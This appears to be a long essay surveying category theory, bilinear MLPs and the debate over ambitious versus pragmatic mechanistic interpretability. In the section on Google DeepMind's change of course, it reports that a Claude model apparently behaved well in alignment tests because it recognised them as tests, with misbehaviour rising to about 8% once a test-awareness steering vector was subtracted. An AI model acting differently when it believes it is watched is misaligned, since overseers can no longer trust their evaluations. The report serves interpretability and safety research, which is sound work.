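ReLU networks compute piecewise-linear functions. *The Topos of Transformer Networks* (Villani and McBurney, 2024) claims that these functions form a *pretopos*, a category with a weaker logic than a *topos*. A topos is a category with enough structure to interpret higher-order logic, in which statements can be about properties and functions as well as individual things.

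Villani and McBurney split attention into two steps. The first, `choose`, uses the input to pick a linear function, and the second, `eval`, applies that function to the input. Because `choose` outputs a function, a category that describes attention this way needs an object whose elements are functions. They enlarge the category of piecewise-linear functions into a topos that has such objects, and prove that it contains transformers. They conclude that ReLU, convolutional and recurrent networks use first-order logic, while transformers are "higher-order reasoners".

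I don't think the theorem supports this conclusion. Any function f can be split in the same way by letting `choose` map x to the constant function with value f(x). The proof treats the input of `choose` as a set with no notion of nearness, so this works even if f is discontinuous. The enlarged category also contains all the ReLU networks. The two groups do differ in that attention is not piecewise linear, which is clear from the softmax without any topos theory. MLPs with smooth neurons are not piecewise linear either.

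It is also doubtful that a property of the category carries over to a network in it. Higher-order logic can be used to describe the objects and morphisms of a topos, but a single morphism may be very simple. For example, sets and functions form a topos, and the function that doubles a number is one of its morphisms.

The idea of a linear function chosen by the input has a practical use, though. Atad, Zimerman and colleagues (2026), in *TensorLens*, write an entire transformer as one linear operator for a given input. They hold the attention weights and normalisation factors at their values for that input, and replace each nonlinear function φ(z) with multiplication by the number φ(z)/z. Composing all the layers gives, for each output position i,

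output i = Σⱼ Tᵢⱼ xⱼ,

where xⱼ is the input vector at position j and Tᵢⱼ is a matrix. They report that T reflects the model's behaviour better than earlier ways of combining attention matrices across layers. But for 100 tokens and 768 dimensions it has 5.9 billion entries, so they usually reduce each Tᵢⱼ to a single number. A different prompt also gives a different T, which makes it a record of one run. The rule that produces T from the prompt is the algorithm that we wanted to understand.

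### Text as a category

Category theory can also describe the text that a model learns from. In *An Enriched Category Theory of Language* (2021), Bradley, Terilla and Vlassopoulos take pieces of text as objects. Between two texts x and y they put a number instead of a set of morphisms, namely the probability π(y|x) that x continues as y. This makes the category *enriched* over the interval from 0 to 1, and composition becomes the rule

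π(y|x) · π(z|y) ≤ π(z|x).

Suppose "red" continues as "red apple" with probability 0.02, and "red apple" continues as "red apple pie" with probability 0.1. Then the probability that "red" continues as "red apple pie" must be at least their product, 0.002. If we use the negative logarithm of each probability as a distance, this rule becomes the triangle inequality, and improbable continuations are far away.

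They then represent each text by its probabilities for all possible continuations, and define logical operations such as entailment on these representations. This loses no information by the *Yoneda lemma*, a basic theorem of category theory, which states that an object's relations to all the others determine it up to isomorphism. The representations resemble the belief states of computational mechanics, which also summarise a history by everything it implies about the future.

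Because π describes only a model's outputs, two transformers that assign the same probabilities give the same enriched category, even if they compute those probabilities by different algorithms. For reverse engineering, the construction could help specify what a mechanism has to achieve, but finding the mechanism would still require looking at weights and activations.

### When does an explanation fit a network?

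*Towards Compositional Interpretability for XAI* (Tull, Lorenz et al., 2024) applies the separation of syntax and semantics to explanations. It defines a model as a functor from diagrams to functions, and shows that this definition covers decision trees, linear models, causal models and transformers with a fixed input length. An interpretation then has an abstract part, which assigns a meaning such as "brightness" to a wire or box, and a concrete part, which assigns meanings such as "dark" to particular values such as 0.

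If enough parts of a diagram have meanings, one can use it to reason about the model. For example, an input cannot influence an output if no path of wires connects them. One can also replace a box to represent an intervention, or use equations between boxes to rewrite the diagram and so explain the output. The parts of a decision tree come with meanings, but Tull and colleagues note that transformer components such as attention heads typically lack any prior interpretation. Their theory describes what interpretability researchers would have to supply to reason about a transformer in this way.

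Gauderis and colleagues try to turn this into a standard for mechanistic interpretability. Theirs is a 2026 workshop paper of definitions and theorems, with no experiment on a trained model. It begins with a consistency condition. Write ⟦f⟧ for the function in box f, I_S for the map that explains boxes, and I_C for the map that explains functions. The condition is

I_S(f) = I_C(⟦f⟧)

for every box, and likewise for whole diagrams. Going from a box straight to its explanation must give the same result as going through its function. Mathematicians say that such a diagram of maps *commutes*. The condition rules out a label that nobody has checked against what the component does, as well as an account of the outputs that has no connection to the network's parts. It also means that two heads with the same function must receive the same explanation.

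By itself the condition is easy to satisfy, since one could label every box "a mathematical function". Gauderis and colleagues therefore add *compositional faithfulness*. The explanation of each box must be detailed enough to rebuild its function, so there has to be a map R from explanations back to functions for which

d(⟦f⟧, R(I_S(f))) ≤ ε.

Here d measures the difference between two functions on the inputs the researcher cares about, and ε is the permitted error. The explanation "this head copies the token it attends to" would pass only if someone could translate it into a matrix within ε of the head's actual OV matrix.

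Their argument that rebuilding every part necessarily recovers the behaviour of the whole holds when ε is zero. With a positive ε, errors can grow from box to box. If each box can double the error in its input and then add ε, ten boxes in a row can produce an error of 1,023ε. Gross and colleagues ran into a similar problem when small approximation errors ruined their shorter proofs, so a standard for each component still needs a bound on how the errors combine.

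### Looking for a shorter diagram

Many explanations may pass the faithfulness test, so Gauderis and colleagues choose among them by minimum description length. They divide this length into two terms. The *representation complexity* is the number of bits needed to describe the wiring and the functions in the boxes. The *interpretation complexity* is the number of bits needed to explain those functions to a person.

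A *refinement* replaces one diagram with another that has the same overall function, and it is *compressive* if it doesn't raise the representation complexity. The worked example is an invented linear classifier with 64 input features and four outputs, two for animals and two for colours. Each weight counts as 8 bits, and each box or wire counts as 16.

| Diagram | Wiring (bits) | Weights (bits) | Total |
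|---|---|---|---|
| One 4 × 64 matrix | 48 | 2,048 | 2,096 |
| Shared hidden layer feeds both animals and colours | 160 | 1,664 | 1,824 |
| Hidden layer feeds only animals | 144 | 1,600 | 1,744 |

The last step saves 80 bits by removing one wire and eight weights. It leaves the function unchanged only if those weights had no effect, in which case the new diagram shows that the network handles the two questions separately.

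Under the *parsimony criterion*, a compressive refinement makes the explanation shorter overall exactly when it reduces representation complexity by at least as much as it increases interpretation complexity. This follows immediately from defining the total as the sum of the two, so the criterion only compares the two changes and can't predict which refinements will succeed. Applying it requires a value for interpretation complexity, which depends on the reader.

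Gauderis and colleagues suggest avoiding this measurement by choosing a code that gives shorter descriptions to diagrams that people find easier to understand, such as sparse ones. They prove that compression can't increase the total if the code ranks diagrams in the same order as their interpretation complexity, but earlier experiments on compression left open whether any practical code does so. They also prove that the total is an upper limit on the length of the explanation's shortest description, so lowering the total doesn't necessarily lower that length.

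To try the framework on a language model, someone would first have to choose d, ε, the inputs and the code. They would then need an algorithm to search the possible diagrams, a much larger space than the subsets of an existing network's components. Finally, people would have to explain the boxes and test those explanations, two tasks that Gauderis and colleagues leave for separate work. Existing methods cover part of the search. For example, the parameter decompositions of Bushnaq and colleagues look for short descriptions of weights without using categories.

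### Weights that one can read directly

Gauderis and colleagues suggest using *tensor networks* to make faithfulness and complexity easy to compute. A tensor is an array of numbers with any number of indices, so a vector has one and a matrix has two. In a tensor network, each box is a tensor and each wire between two boxes is an index to sum over. An ordinary MLP doesn't have this form, because it applies the function σ between its two matrices.

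Pearce, Dooms and colleagues (2024), in *Bilinear MLPs enable weight-based mechanistic interpretability*, train networks without σ. Sharkey had suggested such layers in 2023, and *Weight-based Decomposition* (2024) had already shown how to split them into eigenvectors. A *bilinear* MLP computes

MLP(h) = P(Wh ⊙ Vh),

where W, V and P are matrices and ⊙ multiplies two vectors entry by entry. Each output is therefore a sum of products of two inputs. To see what drives the output in a direction u, one combines the weights into a symmetric matrix M, so that

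u·MLP(h) = hᵀMh = Σᵢ λᵢ(vᵢ·h)²,

where λᵢ and vᵢ are the eigenvalues and perpendicular unit eigenvectors of M. This is exact for every input, and finding the eigenvectors requires no data.

For example, let h = (n, b), where n is 1 if the current word is a negation and b is 1 if the context is negative in tone. A matrix M with rows (0, ½) and (½, 0) gives hᵀMh = nb, which is a logical AND. Its eigenvalues are ½ and −½, with eigenvectors along (1, 1) and (1, −1), so

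nb = ¼(n + b)² − ¼(n − b)².

If only one of the two is present, the terms cancel. If both are present, the first term is 1 and the second is 0.

Pearce and colleagues found almost this pattern in a six-layer transformer trained on simple children's stories. One sparse autoencoder feature was active on words like "not" and raised the probability of positive words such as "good". Its matrix had two outlier eigenvalues, 0.62 and −0.66, and the strongest interactions were between negations and features that promote negative words. On inputs where the feature was active, the two eigenvectors alone predicted the strength of its activation with a correlation of 0.76.

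They chose this circuit because it was a clear case, but simple structure was common. In three language models with up to 16 layers, a single eigenvector predicted the strength of active features with an average correlation of about 0.65. With two eigenvectors, the correlation exceeded 0.75 for most features. The team also used eigenvectors to design patterns from a digit classifier's weights, without running the model. Adding these patterns to images made the classifier misread the digits more often than adding scrambled versions did.

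In another test, they trained a bilinear network on a task from a public interpretability challenge. The network had to decide whether an image resembled a hidden target or its photographic negative. The eigenvector with by far the largest eigenvalue showed the target. People who solved the challenge earlier needed the data and a hint, but they worked on the original network, to which this method doesn't apply.

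That is the main restriction on the approach. It requires training new models, although they perform nearly as well as standard ones. Bilinear layers reached the same loss as standard layers for equal training time and a slightly higher loss for equal data. In deeper models, the method still needs data because it relies on a sparse autoencoder to supply the output directions u. The eigenvectors have to be perpendicular, and nothing guarantees that each one has a single meaning. The method also leaves the softmax in attention unchanged.

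### How much of this needs category theory?

Analyzing a single bilinear layer doesn't require category theory. Pearce and colleagues use a tensor with three indices and the spectral theorem, both of which are standard linear algebra.

Diagrams become more useful when several layers are stacked. Two bilinear layers in a row multiply four inputs together, and twelve multiply up to 4,096. For 512 dimensions, one layer's full tensor has 134 million entries and the tensor for two layers has 35 trillion. The second is impractical to write out, but one can keep it as a diagram of small boxes and look for equations that simplify the wiring. Physicists worked with tensor networks in this way without treating them as categories, so even here category theory mainly justifies the diagrams. Gauderis and colleagues cite early work by Dooms and colleagues (2024) and Hamreras and colleagues (2025) as signs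 that such methods could scale.

A sceptic could say that the rest of the framework also renames familiar ideas. Evaluating a network part by part becomes a functor, checking a label against a component's behaviour becomes a commuting condition, and finding a smaller equivalent network becomes a compressive refinement. The reply is that shared definitions make explanations easier to compare and combine. Gauderis and colleagues sort existing methods by how closely the new diagram must follow the old one:

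| Method | What must match the original | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Attention heads as units | the diagram itself | mechanisms that cross heads or share one |
| Transcoders | each component separately | regularities that span several components |
| Attribution graphs | only the overall function | whether a given original component has a counterpart |
| Weight-sparse transformers | nothing, since the sparse model is new | how any existing model works |

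I find the table useful because it shows that as methods have progressed towards more natural units, their connection to the original network has loosened. But one could draw it up from the definitions of the methods, without functors. The claim about combining explanations is more substantial, but it is also the one that approximation errors weaken.

The permutation networks would be a good first test of whether the framework adds more than notation. Researchers could write the coset and ρ-set accounts as two diagrams, using the same code and error measure, and count the bits each one takes. Wu and colleagues have already compared these accounts by the accuracy each can guarantee, so researchers could check the result against an independent ranking.

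## Is a trained network regular enough for mathematics to describe?

The permutation networks would be a good test case for category theory because researchers already have short descriptions of many of them. Nobody knows whether a large language model has a short description. The debate about this mixes three questions that can have different answers: whether trained networks have regularities, whether existing mathematics can describe those regularities, and whether theory can develop fast enough to apply to current models.

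### The case for a mathematical theory

Becker-Kahn argued in *On Developing a Mathematical Theory of Interpretability* (2023) that making interpretability work reliably on large models may require a much more general theory than now exists. He worried that mathematical results would come too late to help much, because proving a theorem takes far longer than making an informal observation. Mathematicians may end up adding rigour to what others have found, or building narrow models of known effects.

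He took hope from two other fields. Algebraic topology began with simple intuitions, such as that a shape may have room for a sphere but not for the ball inside it. To make these rigorous, mathematicians had to settle low-level details, such as how the order of a triangle's corners should affect the definition of its boundary. The finished theory gave them tools for studying new shapes, including the matrices used to count the holes in a set of activations. Similarly, a theorem about superposition in a toy model may be a necessary step toward understanding an AI system's reasoning, even if it seems far removed from it.

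The other field is mathematical physics, which relies on the representations of Lie groups (groups of continuous symmetries, such as rotations). Physicists had such a developed theory to use only because a large community of pure mathematicians had worked on related questions, mostly for their own reasons. Becker-Kahn concluded that mathematicians working on interpretability should partly follow their own sense of what is natural.

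Physics describes nature, which may suit mathematical description in a way that a network trained by gradient descent does not. Becker-Kahn said he could not tell how big a problem this was. One commenter replied that networks are physical systems and therefore natural. Another pointed out that precise predictions are also hard in some natural sciences, such as molecular biology and ecology, so being natural may not be enough to make a system suit mathematical description.

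Later work has partly answered the worry that mathematics only describes structure researchers have already found. Shai and colleagues calculated a fractal of belief states before looking for it in a transformer, and Adler and Shavit designed their codes before anyone looked for them in trained networks. However, these networks were small and trained on artificial data.

### Answers to common objections

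Simon and colleagues are more confident. They call mechanistic interpretability "largely a qualitative science" but argue that a mathematical theory of deep learning is possible. Researchers know a network's architecture, data and training rule, and they can record every weight, activation and gradient, so the main obstacle is complexity. *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* argues similarly that closed, deterministic systems we designed ourselves should be easier to understand than living ones, which biologists study despite the difficulty.

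Full access to a network doesn't guarantee that it has a short description. A table of a million random digits is also closed, deterministic and completely visible, but it almost certainly has no description much shorter than itself.

Simon and colleagues also answer five common objections:

| Objection | Reply |
|---|---|
| Researchers have tried for decades and failed. | Large networks are recent and offer new effects to measure, more people now work on them, and major sciences usually take decades. |
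| Theory covers only networks far simpler than language models. | Theories of small parts are already useful, even without a theory of the whole. |
| High-level behaviour is what matters. | Networks need study at several levels, comparable to physics, biology and psychology. |
| We need a theory of data instead. | We need both, because a model's structure depends on the data and on how the model learns from them. |
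| AI will understand itself before we do. | Theory is useful now, experts will probably work alongside AI for some time, and human oversight requires a theory people can read. |

Good evidence supports the reply about small parts. Normally, the best learning rate (the size of each training step) falls as a transformer gets wider. But it stays nearly constant under a scaling rule that theorists derived by studying infinitely wide networks, so engineers can tune a small model and use the same settings for a large one. The theory doesn't yet fully explain why this works so well at ordinary widths.

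But we can't infer from a good learning rate which algorithm the model will learn. Simon and colleagues accept that their theory alone will be too low-level to answer questions about meaning. They expect interpretability researchers to find mechanisms and theorists to explain why training produces them.

### Why Google DeepMind's team changed course

Neel Nanda's team at Google DeepMind said in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025) that it had turned away from complete reverse engineering. The team now chooses problems that matter for the safety of advanced AI and measures progress with *proxy tasks*, tests with a clear result that researchers can run on today's models. It tries simple methods first and develops new ones only if those fail.

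The team said that ambitious work, including its own, had made disappointing progress. Most existing techniques struggled with large models that reason at length and use tools. Newer models had also begun to show behaviour relevant to safety, such as recognising when someone was testing them, which researchers could study directly.

Much of the team's evidence concerns sparse autoencoders, which it researched for much of 2024. It reduced the error in reconstructed activations but could not tell how a given error affected understanding of the model. It learned more from proxy tasks. The team had predicted that a classifier based on sparse features would handle new kinds of data better, but this was mostly false. Sparse features were more useful for finding things nobody had thought to look for, such as an internal representation of whether the model can recall facts about a person or thing.

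*Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* (Nanda, 2025) also draws on a case from Anthropic. Claude Sonnet 4.5 showed no misaligned behaviour in Anthropic's existing alignment tests, apparently because it recognised them as tests. When researchers subtracted a steering vector for recognising tests, the rate of misaligned behaviour rose to about 8%. The best vector came from a single pair of contrasting prompts, and sparse autoencoders did no better. Subtracting the vector might have caused the misbehaviour instead of revealing it, but Nanda's team doesn't think so.

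These results are good evidence that partial understanding can be useful, but only weak evidence that networks lack regularities. The steering result itself depends on a simple regularity, because a change along one direction affected behaviour across a set of tests.

According to Wiblin, who interviewed Nanda in 2025, Nanda thinks the field's most ambitious vision is "probably dead". Nanda's team is more cautious in its own post, writing that full reverse engineering might still work with enough time and investment, and should be one bet among several.

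### The reply from those who continued

Days later, a member of OpenAI's interpretability team defended the original goal in a personal post, *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*. The post compares mechanistic understanding to using a debugger instead of guessing from a program's printed output. If developers don't know why a safety method works, they can't tell when it will stop working.

The post compares two circuits as evidence of progress. The 2022 circuit for indirect object identification contained over two dozen attention heads, or more than 1,500 separate channels, and didn't cover the MLPs. By late 2025, the OpenAI team could explain behaviours of roughly similar complexity with about six channels and neurons. The team also used a slightly stricter test, replacing everything outside the circuit with averages over all the training text instead of over examples of the task.

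However, the team obtained these circuits by training new models with sparse connections, so the circuits are not direct evidence that ordinary models contain anything as simple. The post argues that the method could probably be extended to existing models, but acknowledges that every current method scores zero on the strictest tests available and that full understanding may be impossible.

One commenter objected that the world is very detailed, AI systems inherit much of this detail, and no person can hold all of it in mind. Someone who looked up only the relevant parts would still have to show that no hidden structure elsewhere in the model changes the answer.

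The disagreement was still active in 2026, when Lee and Arcuschin Moreno proposed a programme in *Workshop on Mechanistic Interpretability* to foster debate between the two approaches at a major machine-learning conference.

### Do trained networks have regularities?

Google DeepMind's post suggests that networks contain some legible structure, which drives their main behaviour, and a "long tail of increasingly messy and arcane heuristics". The heuristics found in networks that do arithmetic fit this view, as does the observation that larger sparse autoencoders capture concepts that smaller ones leave in their errors. The team says its change of course doesn't depend on this view.

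A network could rely on a long tail of minor rules and still follow a simple law. Suppose its performance depends on a million rules, and the rule ranked k contributes in proportion to 1/k. The top 100 rules account for 36% of the total, and the top 10,000 for 68%. One short formula gives the size of every contribution, but it doesn't explain what any rule does.

Some researchers hope to find laws that do reveal something about mechanisms. PrincInt's *Introducing PIRAMID* (2026) announced a research group that applies statistical physics to interpretability. The group assumes that a network's individual weights and activations are too irregular to reason about directly, while its overall loss hides the structure the group cares about. It therefore looks for statistics between these levels. It hoped to use one of these statistics within months to predict and explain how a real model generalises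 or gains a capability. Such a prediction would test the approach much better than the analogy with physics does.

The analogy may also fit untrained networks better than trained ones. In *Interpretability*, a talk about work at Anthropic, Batson (2026) compares untrained networks to physical systems, which random matrices can model, and trained networks to biological systems "full of idiosyncrasy", which contain accidents of their history as well as robust structures. He thinks researchers still lack a strong theory of how the data, model and training produce these structures.

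The best evidence for regularity may be that different networks end up alike. Simon and colleagues cite image generators with different architectures that produce nearly identical pictures from the same random noise. They also cite evidence that as language models improve, their activations become more similar to those of vision models, although the result depends on how similarity is measured. But similar outputs or representations don't imply a shared algorithm. For example, GPT-2 and Pythia seem to use different circuits to identify indirect objects.

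Regularities might also exist only locally. A mathematician commenting on *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* asked whether every small region of the data could have its own mechanistic explanation even if the whole model has none, and was using sheaves to explore the question.

### Does existing mathematics fit?

A commenter on Becker-Kahn's essay doubted that interpretability needs new mathematics, since *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* used only existing tensor algebra. Becker-Kahn replied that a theorem about matrices can be new even though matrices are not. Wu and colleagues' work on the permutation networks illustrates his point. They defined ρ-sets using standard group theory, but had to find the right definition before they could explain both earlier accounts.

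For language models, researchers still have to find a good definition of a feature. Simon and colleagues list four assumptions that interpretability researchers often make:

- Features are directions in activation space.
- Features and circuits occupy particular parts of the network.
- Each feature or circuit matters for only a small fraction of inputs.
- Complex computations consist of simpler ones.

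Some researchers want a theory that derives each assumption from training and data and shows when it holds. One difficulty is that meaningful categories are hard to define with formulas. For example, nobody knows how to write down a function that distinguishes photographs of dogs from those of cats, so people train networks to do it.

Even a correct theorem may not apply in practice. In *Dmitry Vaintrob's Shortform*, Vaintrob calls the mathematical correctness of singular learning theory "true but boring" for realistic models. In the worst case, guaranteeing its predictions takes a number of samples that grows exponentially with some power of the number of parameters. He adds that theories of complex systems often work despite such worst cases, so this doesn't settle whether the theory applies. Still, the measurements in Pythia-1B depended heavily on the sampler's settings, which is a reason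 to take the gap between theory and practice seriously.

Proofs about networks have a similar problem. In episode 40 of the AXRP podcast (2025), Jason Gross gave the example of random directions, which are usually almost perpendicular. Proving this for a particular set requires computing the dot product of every pair, or about 500 billion products for a million directions. A faster proof would require choosing the directions systematically or solving open problems in theoretical computer science. Gross suggested rearranging networks so that things that happen to work on average work systematically. He had found no fundamental obstacle to proofs about larger networks.

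A network's regularity may therefore depend partly on how people build it. Sparse connections and bilinear layers make networks easier to analyse, but Nanda's team sees no sign that inherently interpretable designs will become efficient enough for the largest models.

### Can theory keep pace with new models?

Becker-Kahn described his proposal as a strategy for long timelines, because it would probably take many experienced researchers many years. In the comments, he said he had not pursued it, partly because too few people were working on it and secure funding was hard to find. In explaining a move away from mechanistic interpretability, Tan described frontier systems as a "rapidly receding horizon" when seen from transformer circuits.

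Nanda's team wants its work to be useful within about ten years and gives extra weight to the next two to five. It recommends against starting exploratory projects with toy models or GPT-2-small, because their quirks may not carry over to current systems. A commenter replied that Newton and Darwin could not have predicted the uses of their theories, and certainly not within ten years. The team agrees that some researchers should follow their curiosity but thinks too many already do.

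Theory that develops slowly could still be useful if its results carried over from one model to the next, as the scaling rule for learning rates does. PrincInt argues that methods based on general principles of learning are more likely to keep working when the architecture changes than methods based only on today's probes. *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* expresses the similar hope that fully understanding a model like GPT-1 would teach researchers how to make an interpretable GPT-2. This is untested because nobody fully understands a model of that size yet.

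AI systems might also speed up the theoretical work. PrincInt's *Statistical Physics for Ambitious Interpretability* (2026) describes a workshop where Pierfrancesco Beneventano of MIT presented pAI/MSc, a multi-agent AI system that proposes, derives and verifies new theoretical results about machine learning. The account reports no results from the system about how trained networks compute. An automated proof could also be correct without helping anyone understand the network. For example, running the models that find the largest of four numbers on every input gives the most accurate guarantee but doesn't show how they do it.
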